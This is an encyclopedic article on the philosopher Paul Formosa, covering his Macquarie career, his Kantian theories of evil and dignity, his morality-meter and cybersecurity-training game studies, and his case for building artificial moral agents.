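# Paul Formosa: from Kantian ethics to the ethics of artificial intelligence

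## Career and posts at Macquarie University

Paul Formosa is a professor of philosophy at Macquarie University in Sydney. He writes on Kantian ethics, moral evil, human dignity and the ethics of technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI) and video games. As of 2026 he is Research Training Director in the School of Humanities, according to his Macquarie staff profile and his page on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers. The staff profile lists almost 100 research outputs and more than 2,000 citations.

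### Posts and research centres

Before Macquarie, Formosa was at the University of Queensland. *The Problems with Evil* (2008) and *Kant on the Limits of Human Evil* (2009) both list his address there. The second article gives his title as "Dr", so he had a doctorate by then. Neither of his 2026 biographies lists his degrees or names a thesis.

He joined Macquarie in 2009 as a postdoctoral fellow. In a staff interview with the university, he said he moved there because of the quality and reputation of its philosophy department.

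His next fellowship was a Discovery Early Career Researcher Award (DECRA) from the Australian Research Council (ARC), the national research funder. A DECRA supports one researcher near the start of a career. The Australian Research Council (2025) still offers the award, alongside fellowships for more senior people. Discovery Projects, a separate ARC scheme, pay for a defined piece of research under one or more "chief investigators", the academics who carry it out and answer for it. Under the Australian Research Council (2014) rules for both schemes, the money goes to the university that applies, not to the researcher.

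Formosa had his DECRA by February 2012, when the Australasian Association of Philosophy advertised for a doctoral student to join his project on dignity (*PhD Scholarship*, 2012). He later wrote that the fellowship made possible his 2017 book, *Kantian Ethics, Dignity and Perfection*.

Author notes record his intermediate ranks. The University of Wales Press, which published a volume he co-edited in 2014, lists him as Research Fellow and Lecturer, and a note at the bookseller Alibris lists him as Senior Lecturer. He was an associate professor when he and the philosopher Wendy Rogers hosted the second season of *In the CAVE*, an ethics podcast listed on Podchaser.

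When the staff interview took place, Formosa had recently become a professor and had just taken over as Head of the Department of Philosophy. He was also setting his agenda for 2023 and trying out ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. This suggests that he became head around the end of 2022 or the start of 2023.

The podcast took its name from the Centre for Agency, Values and Ethics (CAVE), Macquarie's research centre for moral philosophy and related fields. University records list Formosa as a chief investigator there from January 2017, under the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie, and his staff profile lists him as a past director but gives no years. CAVE then became the Ethics and Agency Research Centre. The university presented it as new in May 2023, in *Discover our new research centres*, although a department page, *Professor Paul Formosa*, describes it as "previously known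 as CAVE". The announcement listed Formosa in a leadership group of eight. One of the centre's first projects was about how technology can dehumanise people, for instance through algorithmic decisions, and how it can improve them morally, for instance through serious video games or AI advisers.

For a time he was both Head of Department and co-director of the centre, according to his author profile at The Conversation. His current role at the centre is less clear. The 2026 staff profile includes "founding co-Director" among his former posts, while PhilPeople lists him as "current Executive member and founding Co-Director". He may have given up the co-directorship and kept a seat on the executive, which would fit both profiles, but neither states this.

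He has been a chief investigator on three Discovery Projects. He leads the latest, on generative AI and the creative industries, which has about $480,000 in funding and runs from March 2025 to March 2028. His teaching includes a unit on the moral psychology of good and evil and another on philosophy, technology and the future of humanity. He also co-supervises a thesis on the ethics and political philosophy of AI, according to Macquarie University's *Our people*.

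### The Kantian terms

Most of this work draws on the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant. Kant held that reason gives us two sorts of command. Hypothetical imperatives concern how to get something we already want. The categorical imperative, his supreme moral principle, binds all rational beings whatever they want. Kant stated it in several formulas, and Formosa relies mainly on the Formula of Humanity, which requires us to treat persons always as ends in themselves and never merely as means.

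A moral agent is a being that can recognise moral reasons, act on them and answer for what it does. For Kant, this requires freedom and practical reason but not good behaviour, so a murderer is as much a moral agent as a saint.

Autonomy has two senses here. Moral autonomy, the strictly Kantian sense, means giving oneself the moral law through one's own reason. Personal autonomy is the ability to govern one's life by one's own values. The two can conflict, since someone may follow a life plan that is entirely their own and treat other people badly in doing so. In a 2013 article, *Kant's Conception of Personal Autonomy* (abstract on PhilArchive), Formosa asked what that conflict means for a Kantian who also cares about personal autonomy.

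### Early work on evil

One of his first articles, from 2006, was about Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Hannah Arendt had described Eichmann's evil as banal, the work of a thoughtless careerist, and critics complained that she had excused him. Formosa replied that a person can commit evil banally and still be fully responsible for it.

Philosophers disagree about whether to keep using the word "evil". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* calls the two camps evil-sceptics and evil-revivalists, and Formosa is a revivalist. In *The Problems with Evil* he argues that no other word is adequate, because "wrong" understates acts like Hitler's and "violent" only describes them.

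Formosa takes most seriously the objection that talk of evil demonises people, which leads to violence. He answers that the tendency to demonise comes from human psychology. People favour their own group, see outsiders as interchangeable, and blame outsiders' bad acts on character while blaming their own on circumstances. Dropping the word "evil" would not change these habits. He prefers a concept of evil that makes clear how ordinary its perpetrators can be, and he cites Eichmann and Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary volunteers gave what they believed were electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. His argument shows that the word is not the underlying cause of the problem. But he grants that political rhetoric about evil enemies worsens the tendency, and that is almost enough for a sceptic to argue for using the word less.

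Formosa starts from the idea that evil acts are more than merely wrong because of their extreme moral gravity. Torture is evil, for example, while breaking a promise is only wrong. Theories of evil differ over whether that gravity comes from the perpetrator's motives and character, the harm to the victim, the horror of onlookers, or some combination of these.

Formosa's theory of evil considers both the perpetrator and the harm, because grave harm alone does not make an act evil. If a man who has just lost his job drives negligently and kills a pedestrian, the harm is grave, but the act does not seem evil. It would seem evil if he had run the pedestrian down for fun. In the 2008 version of the theory, an evil act is a wrong for which the perpetrator is at least partly responsible, which would normally wreck or end someone's life, and which deserves our strongest condemnation once we know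 the details.

*Kant on the Limits of Human Evil* is Formosa's reply to critics who say Kant was too optimistic about how bad people can be, a charge that makes Kant seem an unlikely source of support for such a theory. They say he denied that anyone can choose evil because it is evil, and that he traced all wrongdoing to self-love, which seems a hopeless explanation of genocide. The philosopher John Silber thought this failure serious enough to discredit Kant's whole moral theory.

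On Formosa's reading, Kant's denial is narrow. Kant ruled out a free being whose reason is itself evil, meaning that it cannot produce moral commands at all. The same faculty of reason produces both hypothetical and categorical imperatives, so a being that lacked categorical imperatives would lack hypothetical ones too. It could not weigh one desire against another and would not be responsible for its acts. Kant also denied that any human could do evil without even the possibility of inner conflict, just as he denied that any human could be perfectly holy.

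That leaves room for a person who chooses evil for its own sake. For Kant, awareness of the moral law produces respect, but it also humiliates our self-conceit. Formosa suggests that the humiliation could turn into hatred of the law, and that someone might break it purely out of spite. Allen Wood, another Kant scholar, had objected that if the morality of an act gave us a motive both to do it and not to do it, our moral condition would be incoherent. Formosa answers that the two feelings have different grounds, since we respect the law because we see that it is valid and resent it because it wounds our pride. In the main text he claims only that such cases are conceptually possible, but in a note he calls it "almost undeniable" that they occur.

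He doubts, though, that spite explains the worst evils, because pointless rebellion looks like vandalism and nobody sustains a genocide that way. He draws instead on Kant's distinction between affects and passions. An affect, such as anger, briefly prevents reflection, whereas a passion, such as hatred, lasts, and the person uses reason to serve it. When one passion crowds out everything else, the person ignores even self-interest. His examples are Captain Ahab in *Moby-Dick* and Hitler, who late in the war used scarce trains to carry Jews to their deaths when his troops needed supplies.

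Formosa reconciles this with Kant's claim about self-love by reading "self-love" as Kant's label for every end that reason could not will for everyone, including ends that ruin the person who pursues them. The reading clears Kant of the charge, but such a broad notion of self-love explains very little, and the account of passions provides nearly all the explanation. That may not trouble Formosa, who points out that someone who rejects the rest of Kant can still accept that account. The argument against an evil reason is harder to accept without the rest of Kant, because it depends on the view that agency consists in rationality. Formosa concedes that it will make little sense to anyone who thinks reason only serves our desires.

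Dignity becomes central in *Evils, Wrongs and Dignity* (2013), which was written with ARC support. By then Formosa had given up the phrase "life-wrecking" because it implies that victims' lives are completely wrecked, which many victims would rightly reject. He refers instead to "very significant" harms and names two kinds that always qualify: life-ending harms, which destroy a person and their dignity, and harms that seriously impair a person's autonomy for a significant period, which are an assault on their dignity.

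The Formula of Humanity provides the link. On a Kantian view, every wrong disrespects a person's dignity, which rests on their capacity for autonomous choice. The more an act damages that capacity, the graver the disrespect. John uses Mary as a mere means if he falsely promises to meet her for coffee. He also does so if he abducts and tortures her, but then he damages her ability to run her own life as well.

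Formosa still takes the perpetrator into account. To judge whether someone acted badly enough for the act to be evil, he looks at how deliberate the act was, how reprehensible the motive was, and how extreme or gratuitous the harm was. He gives no formula for weighing these factors, which have to be judged case by case.

He draws on trauma research to show that evil acts impair autonomy. Acting autonomously takes memory, concentration, imagination and self-respect, and trauma can damage each of them. He cites a 1992 study in which nearly half of women who had survived rape had post-traumatic stress disorder. Long captivity and repeated abuse can do more damage, and the abuser often aims to break the victim's independence. He concludes that philosophers, who have tended to concentrate on genocide and famous murderers, should treat domestic violence, rape and child sexual abuse as central examples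 of evil.

This is the most persuasive part of the article because the theory does more here than match intuitions we already had. It does not cover every case, since great cruelty to an animal or an infant may be evil without impairing autonomy in this sense. Formosa accepts that such harms can count as very significant but leaves open why.

### From evil to technology

In the staff interview, Formosa described his career as a series of interests that each "morphed" into the next. His work on moral evil led him to Kant's account of radical evil, the idea that human nature has a built-in propensity to put other motives ahead of morality. His interest in Kant then led him to dignity, respect and autonomy in general, and from there to the effects of technology on moral agency.

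His publications fit this account, though the topics overlap a good deal. His articles on evil begin in 2006 and those on Kant a year later. Dignity was his main topic from the DECRA project to the 2017 book, but he began writing about video games with Malcolm Ryan in 2016. He also continued to write about evil, publishing a handbook chapter in 2017 and an article on evil and moral education in 2019.

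Formosa wrote about robots before he turned to AI in general. In 2019 he and Sarah Bankins published *When AI Meets PC*, on the unspoken expectations that workers might form of social robots, and in March 2020 the press covered his work on "robo-colleagues". AI became a main subject of his work that June, when he submitted two papers on it and Facebook announced an award to a team that included him, Bankins and Deborah Richards. His later papers covered social media and cybersecurity as well as AI, and his 2026 publications include a chapter on how AI bears on agency, autonomy and moral patiency (the standing of a being to whom others owe moral duties).

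## The 2017 book on Kantian dignity

*Kantian Ethics, Dignity and Perfection* (Cambridge University Press, 2017) came out of Formosa's DECRA project, "Dignity and respect: a Kantian theoretical approach to practical rationality and human agency". Macquarie's Department of Philosophy listed the project's questions in its 2012 advertisement for a doctoral student: why humans, and not other animals, have dignity, whether all humans have it, and how we should acknowledge it in practice. Formosa also planned to work out what the answers meant for bioethics. He organised a conference on human dignity in 2013. The book reworks material from six of his earlier publications.

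The bioethicist Ruth Macklin had called dignity a "useless concept" that respect for persons and their autonomy could replace without loss, and the psychologist Steven Pinker had called it squishy and subjective. Formosa thinks the best answer is to produce one coherent and useful conception of dignity, so he does not rebut them point by point. He grants that other conceptions may be neither coherent nor useful. He also departs from Kant where he thinks Kant was wrong or left a gap, so he calls his view Kantian ethics and does not present it as an exact account of Kant's ethics.

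### Status dignity and achievement dignity

In *Nussbaum, Kant, and the Capabilities Approach to Dignity* (2014), Formosa and Catriona Mackenzie, who led CAVE, explain how everyone can have dignity even though people are also said to lose it. They define dignity as a status that deserves respect, and distinguish two kinds. Status dignity belongs to the person, has no degrees and is usually permanent. Achievement dignity belongs to what a person does or the state they are in, so it can grow, shrink or vanish. Someone who bears a heavy loss with fortitude has a good deal of achievement dignity. If she later loses her temper and abuses a stranger in public, she has less of it, but her status dignity does not change.

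The distinction resolves an apparent contradiction in Kant's texts. Kant attributes dignity to every rational being, but he also writes of the "sublimity and dignity" of a person who fulfils all their duties. Hardly anyone does that, so the second claim seems to deny dignity to almost everyone. On Formosa and Mackenzie's reading, Kant means a status in the first case and an achievement in the second.

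Formosa and Mackenzie apply the same distinction to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who holds that justice requires giving each person a threshold level of certain central capabilities, such as practical reason. Nussbaum writes that all human agents have equal dignity, but also that poverty and oppression deny many people a life worthy of it. They read the first claim as being about status and the second as being about achievement. Debates about euthanasia contain a similar ambiguity. Defenders who speak of dying with dignity tend to mean bodily control and bearing, while opponents mean a status that no illness can remove.

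Formosa devotes four of the book's five chapters to status dignity because it determines how others must treat a person. Virtue earns esteem, but Formosa does not think it entitles anyone to better moral treatment.

### Two formulas that disagree about killing

Kant's Formula of Universal Law requires us to act only on a maxim, or personal policy, that we could also will as a law for everyone. Kant repeatedly asserted that his formulas are equivalent, but *On the Singularity of the Categorical Imperative* points out that he spent little time showing how they could be. Many interpreters, including Formosa, reject the claim. He thinks the Formula of Universal Law expresses an ethics of consistency and the Formula of Humanity an ethics of dignity, and that only the second gives acceptable answers in what he calls "murder and mayhem cases".

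The Formula of Universal Law handles false promises well. Suppose a man borrows money by promising to repay it, but does not intend to. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, and his own lie would fail. He therefore cannot consistently will both his policy and its universal adoption.

Suppose a man makes it his policy to kill anyone who humiliates him. If everyone adopted this policy, killing would still serve his purpose because, unlike a false promise, it does not depend on other people's trust. He might dislike living in such a world, since he would be a target too. But if he cares more about revenge than about his own safety, he can will it without contradicting himself. The test therefore permits his policy, and where it would rule out the policy for a more cautious killer, the reason is the risk to the killer.

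The avenger's act clearly violates the Formula of Humanity, because he destroys a person, whose worth is absolute, to satisfy a desire he merely happens to have. Two principles that give different verdicts on the same case cannot be equivalent, so if the example is sound, Formosa is right that the two formulas are not equivalent. It is harder to settle whether the Formula of Universal Law can be rescued. The Kant scholar Christine Korsgaard distinguishes logical, practical and teleological interpretations of the contradiction on which the test depends, and a defender can search for a version that rules out the avenger's act.

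### Where our worth comes from

To base his whole theory on the Formula of Humanity, Formosa needs to explain why it binds anyone. Moral realists explain this by saying that persons have absolute worth, independent of our reason and choices, and that we should treat them accordingly. Constructivists hold instead that the principle comes from our own reason or will, and that the worth of persons follows from that principle.

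Formosa is a moderate constructivist. Some constructivists go "all the way down" and ground the principle in something we actually do, which raises the question of what binds a person who never does it. Formosa instead grounds it in the nature of practical reason, which every rational agent shares. The principle therefore binds all of them, and each can still regard it as self-imposed because it comes from their own reason. We have dignity because the principle's command endows us with it.

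This also lets him take both sides in a dispute about whether dignity is a value or a rank. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron had pointed out that we respond to a valuable thing by protecting or promoting it, and to a high rank by deferring to its holder. Formosa thinks we owe persons both responses. We should defer to their authority over their own lives, and also protect and develop the rational capacities that make that authority possible.

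I think every realist will find the reversal hard to accept. When a stranger is drowning, the reason to help seems to lie in the stranger, not in the structure of the rescuer's practical reason. Formosa can reply that practical reason commands us to value the stranger for their own sake, but this reply works only if practical reason contains that command, which is the hardest claim in the book to establish.

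Much of Formosa's theory could survive if the realists are right, because they can agree with him about who has dignity. Karl Ameriks, a realist reader of Kant, holds that all humans have it through basic capacities for things like respect and duty, rather than through achievement. Staton (2025), reviewing Ameriks, objects that such qualities surely vary with how a person lives. Formosa and Mackenzie's distinction provides an answer, because what varies is how well someone uses the capacities, which affects only achievement dignity.

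### Buying bread

Kant scholars disagree about whether we can apply the Formula of Humanity by itself. Barbara Herman thinks it only requires us to obey the Formula of Universal Law, which would return Formosa to the principle he has just rejected. Allen Wood thinks it needs extra premises about which acts express disrespect. In *Dignity and Respect* (2014), which he reworked for the book, Formosa sides with Onora O'Neill, who thinks we can apply the formula by itself. He divides it into two principles. The Mere Means Principle forbids using anyone, oneself included, merely as a means. The Ends in Themselves Principle also requires us to support people's rational capacities and the ends they choose.

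Formosa's everyday example is buying bread. A customer uses the baker as a means of getting bread, which is not wrong. He would be using her merely as a means only if he treated her in a way she could not possibly consent to. Formosa explains possible consent as the ability of both people to make the same action their end, even if they want different results from it. Two chess players each want to win, but both want to play this game by these rules. Similarly, the baker wants money and the customer wants lunch, but both want the sale.

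Suppose instead that the customer promises to pay on Friday without intending to. The baker thinks she is agreeing to a sale on credit, and she cannot share his real end because he has hidden it from her. He also violates the Mere Means Principle if he pays in full but ridicules her in front of the other customers. In Formosa's view, contempt treats a person as having a lower standing than others, and it is wrong even if that person agrees to put up with it.

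The Ends in Themselves Principle requires people to help others as well as deal honestly with them. A man who pays every bill but never helps anyone still fails to treat people as ends. He has to make some of other people's ends his own, which means helping them do what they want to do rather than what he thinks would make them happy. If the baker is trying to expand her shop, he might help her with that, but he has no duty to help this baker today, since the principle gives him latitude about whom to help, when and how much. He must also develop his own talents and character, though he has some choice about which talents.

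Possible consent usually requires actual consent, but Formosa allows exceptions of three kinds:

- The person cannot consent at all. A passer-by may give CPR to an unconscious woman whose heart has stopped.
- The person's refusal does not cancel an authority that already exists. A police officer may arrest a criminal who objects.
- The person's agreement cannot authorise the act. Nobody may keep a slave, even a willing one.

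These exceptions are his main departure from O'Neill. On her account, a person can consent only if they could stop or change the action by refusing. Formosa objects that this would rule out all force, including justified force. He treats self-defence separately, arguing that a violent attacker has imposed violent terms on the encounter and so has no grounds for complaint when the victim acts on them. This explains why the victim may fight back, but not how much force they may use.

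A harder case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A woman is about to jump from a bridge because of a depression that will soon lift, after which her life will go well. Formosa thinks a bystander may stop her against her will. He does not want to call her incompetent, because many other people would then fail the standard for competence too. He argues that she has a duty to herself not to destroy her rational capacities for a lesser end, so she rationally must will her own rescue.

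That argument depends entirely on the duty, because her consent is "possible" only in the sense that she ought to give it. The willing slave's refusal is possible only in the same sense. *Never Merely as a Means* makes a related criticism of consent-based readings in general, arguing that Kant's false-promise example involves a duty that consent can waive and has led interpreters to neglect duties that it cannot. Formosa does make room for duties that consent cannot waive, but possible consent then looks more like a way of stating what dignity requires than a test of it.

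In his theory, three people also do not have three times the dignity of one. A soldier who could escape alone therefore has no duty to throw himself on a grenade to save his comrades, although he may choose to.

### Who has dignity, and who does not

In answer to the DECRA project's question about other animals, Formosa holds that a being of any species has status dignity if it has the capacity to will morally for morality's own sake. This capacity requires more than calculation. Formosa and Mackenzie include the ability to imagine another person's position and to apply principles with judgement, as well as emotional capacities such as conscience and self-respect. An ape that qualified would have exactly the same dignity as a human, and Formosa later asked whether a machine could qualify too.

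Formosa's account of dignity depends on what "capacity" means. Formosa and Mackenzie imagine Mary, who speaks no Finnish. She lacks the capacity to speak it compared with a Finn, but has it compared with a dog, because she could learn with enough time and help. Formosa uses this broader sense, and in the book he counts potential whether it is latent, present or realised. A newborn's potential is latent, an ordinary adult's is present and a moral saint's is realised, but all three have the same status dignity.

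Under the narrower sense, young children would lack status dignity because they cannot yet act from moral principle, and the Formula of Humanity would not forbid using them as mere means. That would be a terrible result, and Kant plainly thought the formula did forbid such treatment. The broad sense correctly includes newborns, but it raises the question of when a latent capacity begins, which matters a great deal in arguments about abortion.

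Formosa and Mackenzie give people with severe cognitive disabilities the benefit of the doubt. Disabled people have often turned out to be capable of far more than others expected once they had proper support. Formosa and Mackenzie therefore argue that we should assume everyone, or almost everyone, has the capacity, and spend more on helping them develop it. The policy is humane, but it makes a person's standing depend on our ignorance, so they could lose it if diagnosis improved.

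There is no such doubt about an anencephalic infant, which is born without most of its brain and has no potential for moral willing that care or training could develop. On Formosa's view, it therefore lacks status dignity. He accepts this but replies that the infant is still protected, because we have indirect duties regarding it, which are duties about how we treat the infant that we owe to someone else, and because legislators can protect it by law.

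Formosa and Mackenzie suggest two grounds for the indirect duties. We owe it to those who care deeply about the infant, such as its parents, not to mistreat it. We also owe it to ourselves, because it is hard to keep loving and respecting rational beings while neglecting some humans.

The reply shows that the theory does not permit cruelty, but it explains less well why cruelty to these infants would be wrong. The first ground no longer applies if the parents have abandoned the infant. The second is a claim about human psychology, and it would not apply to a doctor who could mistreat such infants and remain kind to everyone else. Neither ground makes the infant the one who is wronged. Kant gave a similar account of our duties regarding animals. Nussbaum's view does not help a critic on this point, because she requires some "active striving" for dignity and so also excludes anencephalic infants.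 She does include humans who strive a little but have no potential for reason, whom the Kantian view excludes.

Formosa soon joined a research project that began from this objection. The Australian Research Council's *Conferring dignity in law and health care* (2021) records a grant of $265,100 to Monash University for June 2019 to June 2022. The project's stated problem was that belief in inherent dignity excludes people, since not all humans have the relevant inherent traits. The investigators aimed to develop a conception of dignity as conferred, to argue that it can and should be conferred on every human being, and to advise health and aged care services on promoting it. Macquarie University's *Conferring dignity in law and health care* names Linda Barclay as the lead, with Formosa and Suzy Killmister among the other investigators. Killmister also reviewed Formosa's book for the journal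 *Ethics*, in *Paul Formosa, Kantian Ethics, Dignity and Perfection* (2023).

The book is closer to the project than it looks, because it also treats dignity as something we receive, in this case through a command of reason. But in the book only beings with a capacity for morality receive it, and the project's investigators wanted no such limit. Their approach has a different drawback, since people who can confer a status may also refuse to confer it, and inherent dignity appeals to many precisely because nobody can withhold it. Formosa's membership of the team does not show which drawback he now prefers to accept.

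### Living up to it

The last chapter is about achievement dignity, which Formosa equates with virtue. He distinguishes virtue from the moral worth of single actions, because virtue concerns a person's whole character. Virtue has three elements, and each is a duty.

For Formosa, the duty of apathy is a duty to try to rid ourselves of passions such as hatred, which he had already used to explain evil, and of affects such as anger where they matter morally. We should do so because they block rational agency. The duty does not require us to stop feeling altogether.

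The duty to adopt a good disposition requires a revolution in a person's deepest commitment, so that they put morality first whatever the sacrifice. The duty to love morality then requires them to cultivate feelings that support that commitment, including love and respect for themselves and others. Someone who always did the right thing reluctantly would fall short of Formosa's ideal. This is his answer to the common complaint that Kantians have no real place for emotion.

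A person's achievement dignity depends on how far they satisfy all three. This fits apathy and love, which people can have in degrees. It fits the revolution less well, since a commitment to morality at any cost seems to be something a person either has or lacks.

The "perfection" in the book's title is a moral rather than a political ideal, so Formosa is not asking governments to enforce virtue. He also does not think people can reach this ideal alone. *Dignity and Respect* argues that our self-esteem depends heavily on how others treat us, and that we need it to act morally at all. Formosa and Mackenzie find the same concern in Kant, who warned that malicious gossip can dull moral feeling and that ingratitude can destroy the love behind kindness. Formosa therefore wants a "culture of dignity", in which people help sustain one another's capacity for virtue.

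## Games, moral skill and the case for moral machines

Formosa has also studied how people might practise moral choices by playing video games. His main partner in this work is Malcolm Ryan, a senior lecturer in games design and development in Macquarie's School of Computing. Macquarie University's *How good or evil are you when gaming?* describes the two as long-term research partners. Ryan hopes games will mature as art and literature have, and deal with serious moral topics. He and Formosa have also asked whether machines should have moral skills.

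### Morality meters and *The Great Fire*

A morality meter is an on-screen gauge that scores a player's choices as good or evil. Video games have tracked morality since *Ultima IV* in 1985, and meters became popular after *Star Wars: Knights of the Old Republic* in 2003. Critics, including Formosa and Ryan, complain that meters impose the developer's moral views, leave no room between good and evil, and turn morality into a score to maximise. Meters can also give absurd results, as in *Fallout 3*, where a player can make up for mass murder by giving beggars enough bottled water.

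In *Morality Meters and Their Impacts on Moral Choices in Videogames* (2021), Formosa, Ryan and colleagues point out that these criticisms were mostly theoretical. They were hard to test because researchers could rarely change the meter in a commercial game. So Formosa and Ryan built their own game, *The Great Fire*, with a team that included the writer Jane Messer and the cognitive psychologist Stephanie Howarth.

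The player is Frankie, an usher at a cinema in a small Australian town in the 1940s, who has to deal with a murderous psychopath called Harry. The story takes about half an hour and contains eight major choices. The first, whether to accept a free sausage, is only for practice. Each of the others moves the meter 15 points towards Good or Evil.

Some of these choices set morality against self-interest, such as whether Frankie steals a wallet. Two are versions of the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about killing one person to save several. In the first, Frankie can pull a lever to save three children but kill a fourth. In the second, Frankie can save three strangers from an explosion by kicking a chair from under the cinema's kindly boss, hanging him. Frankie can also kick a harmless dog for no reason.

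The researchers used two versions of the meter. The intuitive meter labelled the option most people would immediately find right as Good. The counter-intuitive meter reversed the labels, so kicking the dog earned 15 points for Good. As a check, 42 students played without a meter. Most chose the "intuitive" option every time except for the chair, where they split evenly.

For the qualitative study, 25 university students played the game, 12 with the intuitive meter and 13 with the counter-intuitive one. The team then interviewed them in 13 focus groups, six of which had only one member. In about 32% of the coded responses to the meter, players treated it as a score. In 24% they were indifferent to it, in 23% they rejected it and in 21% they treated it as a moral guide. One player was a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their outcomes, and so ignored the meter when it labelled an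 option evil by Kant's standards. Another knew that stealing was wrong but thought "why not?" on noticing that it earned Good points.

Players rejected the meter about equally often under both settings, but the intuitive meter encouraged them to use it more as a guide and less as a score. They explained their choices with moral reasons more often than any other kind. This counts against the fear that a meter reduces morality to arithmetic, although players may not know what swayed them, or may not want to admit it.

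Players' choices are better evidence on that point. Formosa and colleagues cite a larger study of 89 players, in which those with the intuitive meter made more intuitive choices overall than those with the reversed one. Ryan, McEwan and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of morality meters on ethical decision making in video games*, compared three versions of the meter with a version of the game without one. Players generally ignored the meter when the right choice was clear, but it could influence them when the choice was morally ambiguous. A meter that broadly matched their moral expectations had more influence than one that praised intuitively immoral acts. People seem to treat a meter much like an adviser, consulting it when they are unsure and discounting it if its other advice looks bad.

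Ryan had expected some players to steal if the meter labelled stealing as good. In *Good vs evil*, he told Thwaites (2023) that he was relieved to find the label made no difference, though about 10% of players would steal either way. Thwaites concludes that about 10% of us "will do anything to win", but this goes too far, because someone who steals regardless of the label may just want the money or may not take a fictional theft seriously.

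### Training for cybersecurity

Formosa and Ryan also worked on games for professional training. The Australian Research Council's *Cybersecurity ethics training simulations for values-based decision-making* (2021) records a Discovery Project grant of $412,500 to Macquarie for June 2020 to May 2023. The grant was for research into ways to train people to make ethical decisions in cybersecurity through interactive simulations with virtual characters.

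In *Design of a Serious Game for Cybersecurity Ethics Training* (2022), Ryan, McEwan, Formosa and three colleagues describe how they designed *Prescott & Krueger* for information technology students. They wanted to turn "head knowledge" of ethical principles into everyday habits, and they drew on the psychologist James Rest's Four Component Model. On this model, acting well requires a person to notice that a situation raises a moral issue, judge what is right, give that priority over other aims, and carry it through. Someone can fail at any of these steps. For example, an engineer might reason well about privacy but not notice that a routine data request raises the issue.

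The model helped the team choose learning outcomes and shape the story and mechanics. They had more trouble with Morality Play, a design model that Formosa and Ryan had published with Dan Staines in 2019. It required a "moral toy", a system that players could experiment with. To build one, the team had to model both the low-level workings of computer systems and the ethical meaning of what players did to them.

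Bajwa, Richards and Formosa tested a game in which virtual office workers disagree about ethics (*Providing alternative ethical perspectives through intelligent agents in a serious game*, 2023). The game first teaches five principles: autonomy, justice, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and explicability (being able to explain and answer for a system). The player then works through two cybersecurity scenarios with three virtual agents, each with its own personality and ranking of the principles. After making a choice, the player reads a statement that prompts reflection.

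First-year cybersecurity students understood the principles better after playing, judging by their answers to other scenarios before and after the game. This is encouraging evidence about moral judgement, but judgement is only one of the four components of moral behaviour in the Four Component Model. A student who can identify the right principle may still ignore it under pressure from a manager to meet a deadline.

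### What counts as a moral machine

In *Making Moral Machines*, published online in 2020, Formosa and Ryan ask whether we should build machines that make moral judgements themselves. They respond to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who argued in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018) that nobody had given a good reason to build such machines and called for a moratorium on selling them.

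Formosa and Ryan define an artificial moral agent (AMA) as a robot or program that takes in information from its surroundings, makes its own ethical judgements, and acts on them in complex and new situations without real-time human input. They call all such machines "bots", including those without bodies. They use four levels from the philosopher James Moor, dividing the third in two, to decide which bots qualify as AMAs.

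| Level | Kind of machine | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ethical impact agent | Has effects that matter morally | A kettle that can burn someone |
| 2 | Implicit ethical agent | Behaves safely by design, without representing ethics | A cash machine that pays out the right amount |
| 3a | Explicit ethical agent, domain-specific | Makes ethical judgements in one area | A car that decides whom to hit in an unavoidable crash |
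| 3b | Explicit ethical agent, general-purpose | Makes ethical judgements in almost any situation | None in 2020 |
| 4 | Full ethical agent | Also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something) | An adult human |

Nobody objects to machines designed to be safe, such as kettles, so they reserve the term "AMA" for levels 3 and 4. They concentrate on level 3 to avoid disputes about machine consciousness.

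Their main example is a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash. It counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group, because it is programmed to treat maximising total happiness as right. They think engineers could probably have built a crude version in 2020, but they do not claim that anyone should. The example also shows that levels 2 and 3 can be hard to tell apart. A car told only to "hit as few people as possible" would swerve in the same way, and it is not obvious that adding a utilitarian reason to the program turns a safety feature into a moral judgement. They accept that some cases are borderline.

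Engineers could build an AMA from the top down, by programming a moral theory into it, or from the bottom up, by training it on many examples of moral judgements. The machine ethicists Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen consider a hybrid of the two the most promising approach, and Formosa relies on it in his later work.

### Three objections

Formosa and Ryan answer nine objections. Three are below. The other six concern safety, human extinction, moral prohibitions on making AMAs, the loss of human moral skills, particular uses such as care and war, and responsibility when something goes wrong. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins mention the three below when they survey earlier critics, but their own case does not depend on those objections.

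The first objection is that nobody can build an artificial moral agent (AMA). To show how hard it is to put ethics into computational form, van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite Isaac Asimov's robot stories, in which simple laws conflict and robots need experience and wisdom to resolve the conflict. Formosa and Ryan reply that nobody could write down the rules for expert play at the board game Go either, yet AI learned it. They add that many experts expect artificial general intelligence, which gives us some reason to expect general-purpose AMAs too. The Go example shows that a machine can learn a skill nobody can fully describe, but success at Go can be measured by who wins, and moral choices often have no comparable result.

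A second objection is that robots should remain our slaves. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson had argued that robots should serve human needs and that designers should deliberately avoid making them moral agents. It might be wrong to use a robot as a slave if it became a moral agent. Formosa and Ryan reply that most robots, such as vacuum cleaners, need no moral skill, and that a simple level 3a car would have no important moral status. A general-purpose artificial moral agent without consciousness might have no rights either, but treating a humanlike one badly could encourage us to treat people badly. Formosa had used the same kind of indirect duty in his Kantian work to protect humans who lack status dignity.

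A conscious level 4 machine would deserve rights like ours. Formosa and Ryan say this is a reason to treat it well but not a reason to avoid making it, just as the wrongness of enslaving children is not a reason to avoid having them. They also suggest that such a machine might be better off existing in a world with robot slavery than not existing. This second claim is much less convincing, because people who knew their child would be enslaved would have a strong reason not to have one.

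The third objection is that people disagree about ethics, so there is no agreed theory to program. The philosopher Ryan Tonkens had argued that this makes the project pointless. Formosa and Ryan answer that we agree on a good deal, for instance that killing for fun is wrong, and that medicine and the laws of war have principles with broad support. People also make moral decisions without waiting for agreement, and a self-driving car about to crash would have to do the same. They conclude that disagreement affects how we should build AMAs rather than whether we should build them.

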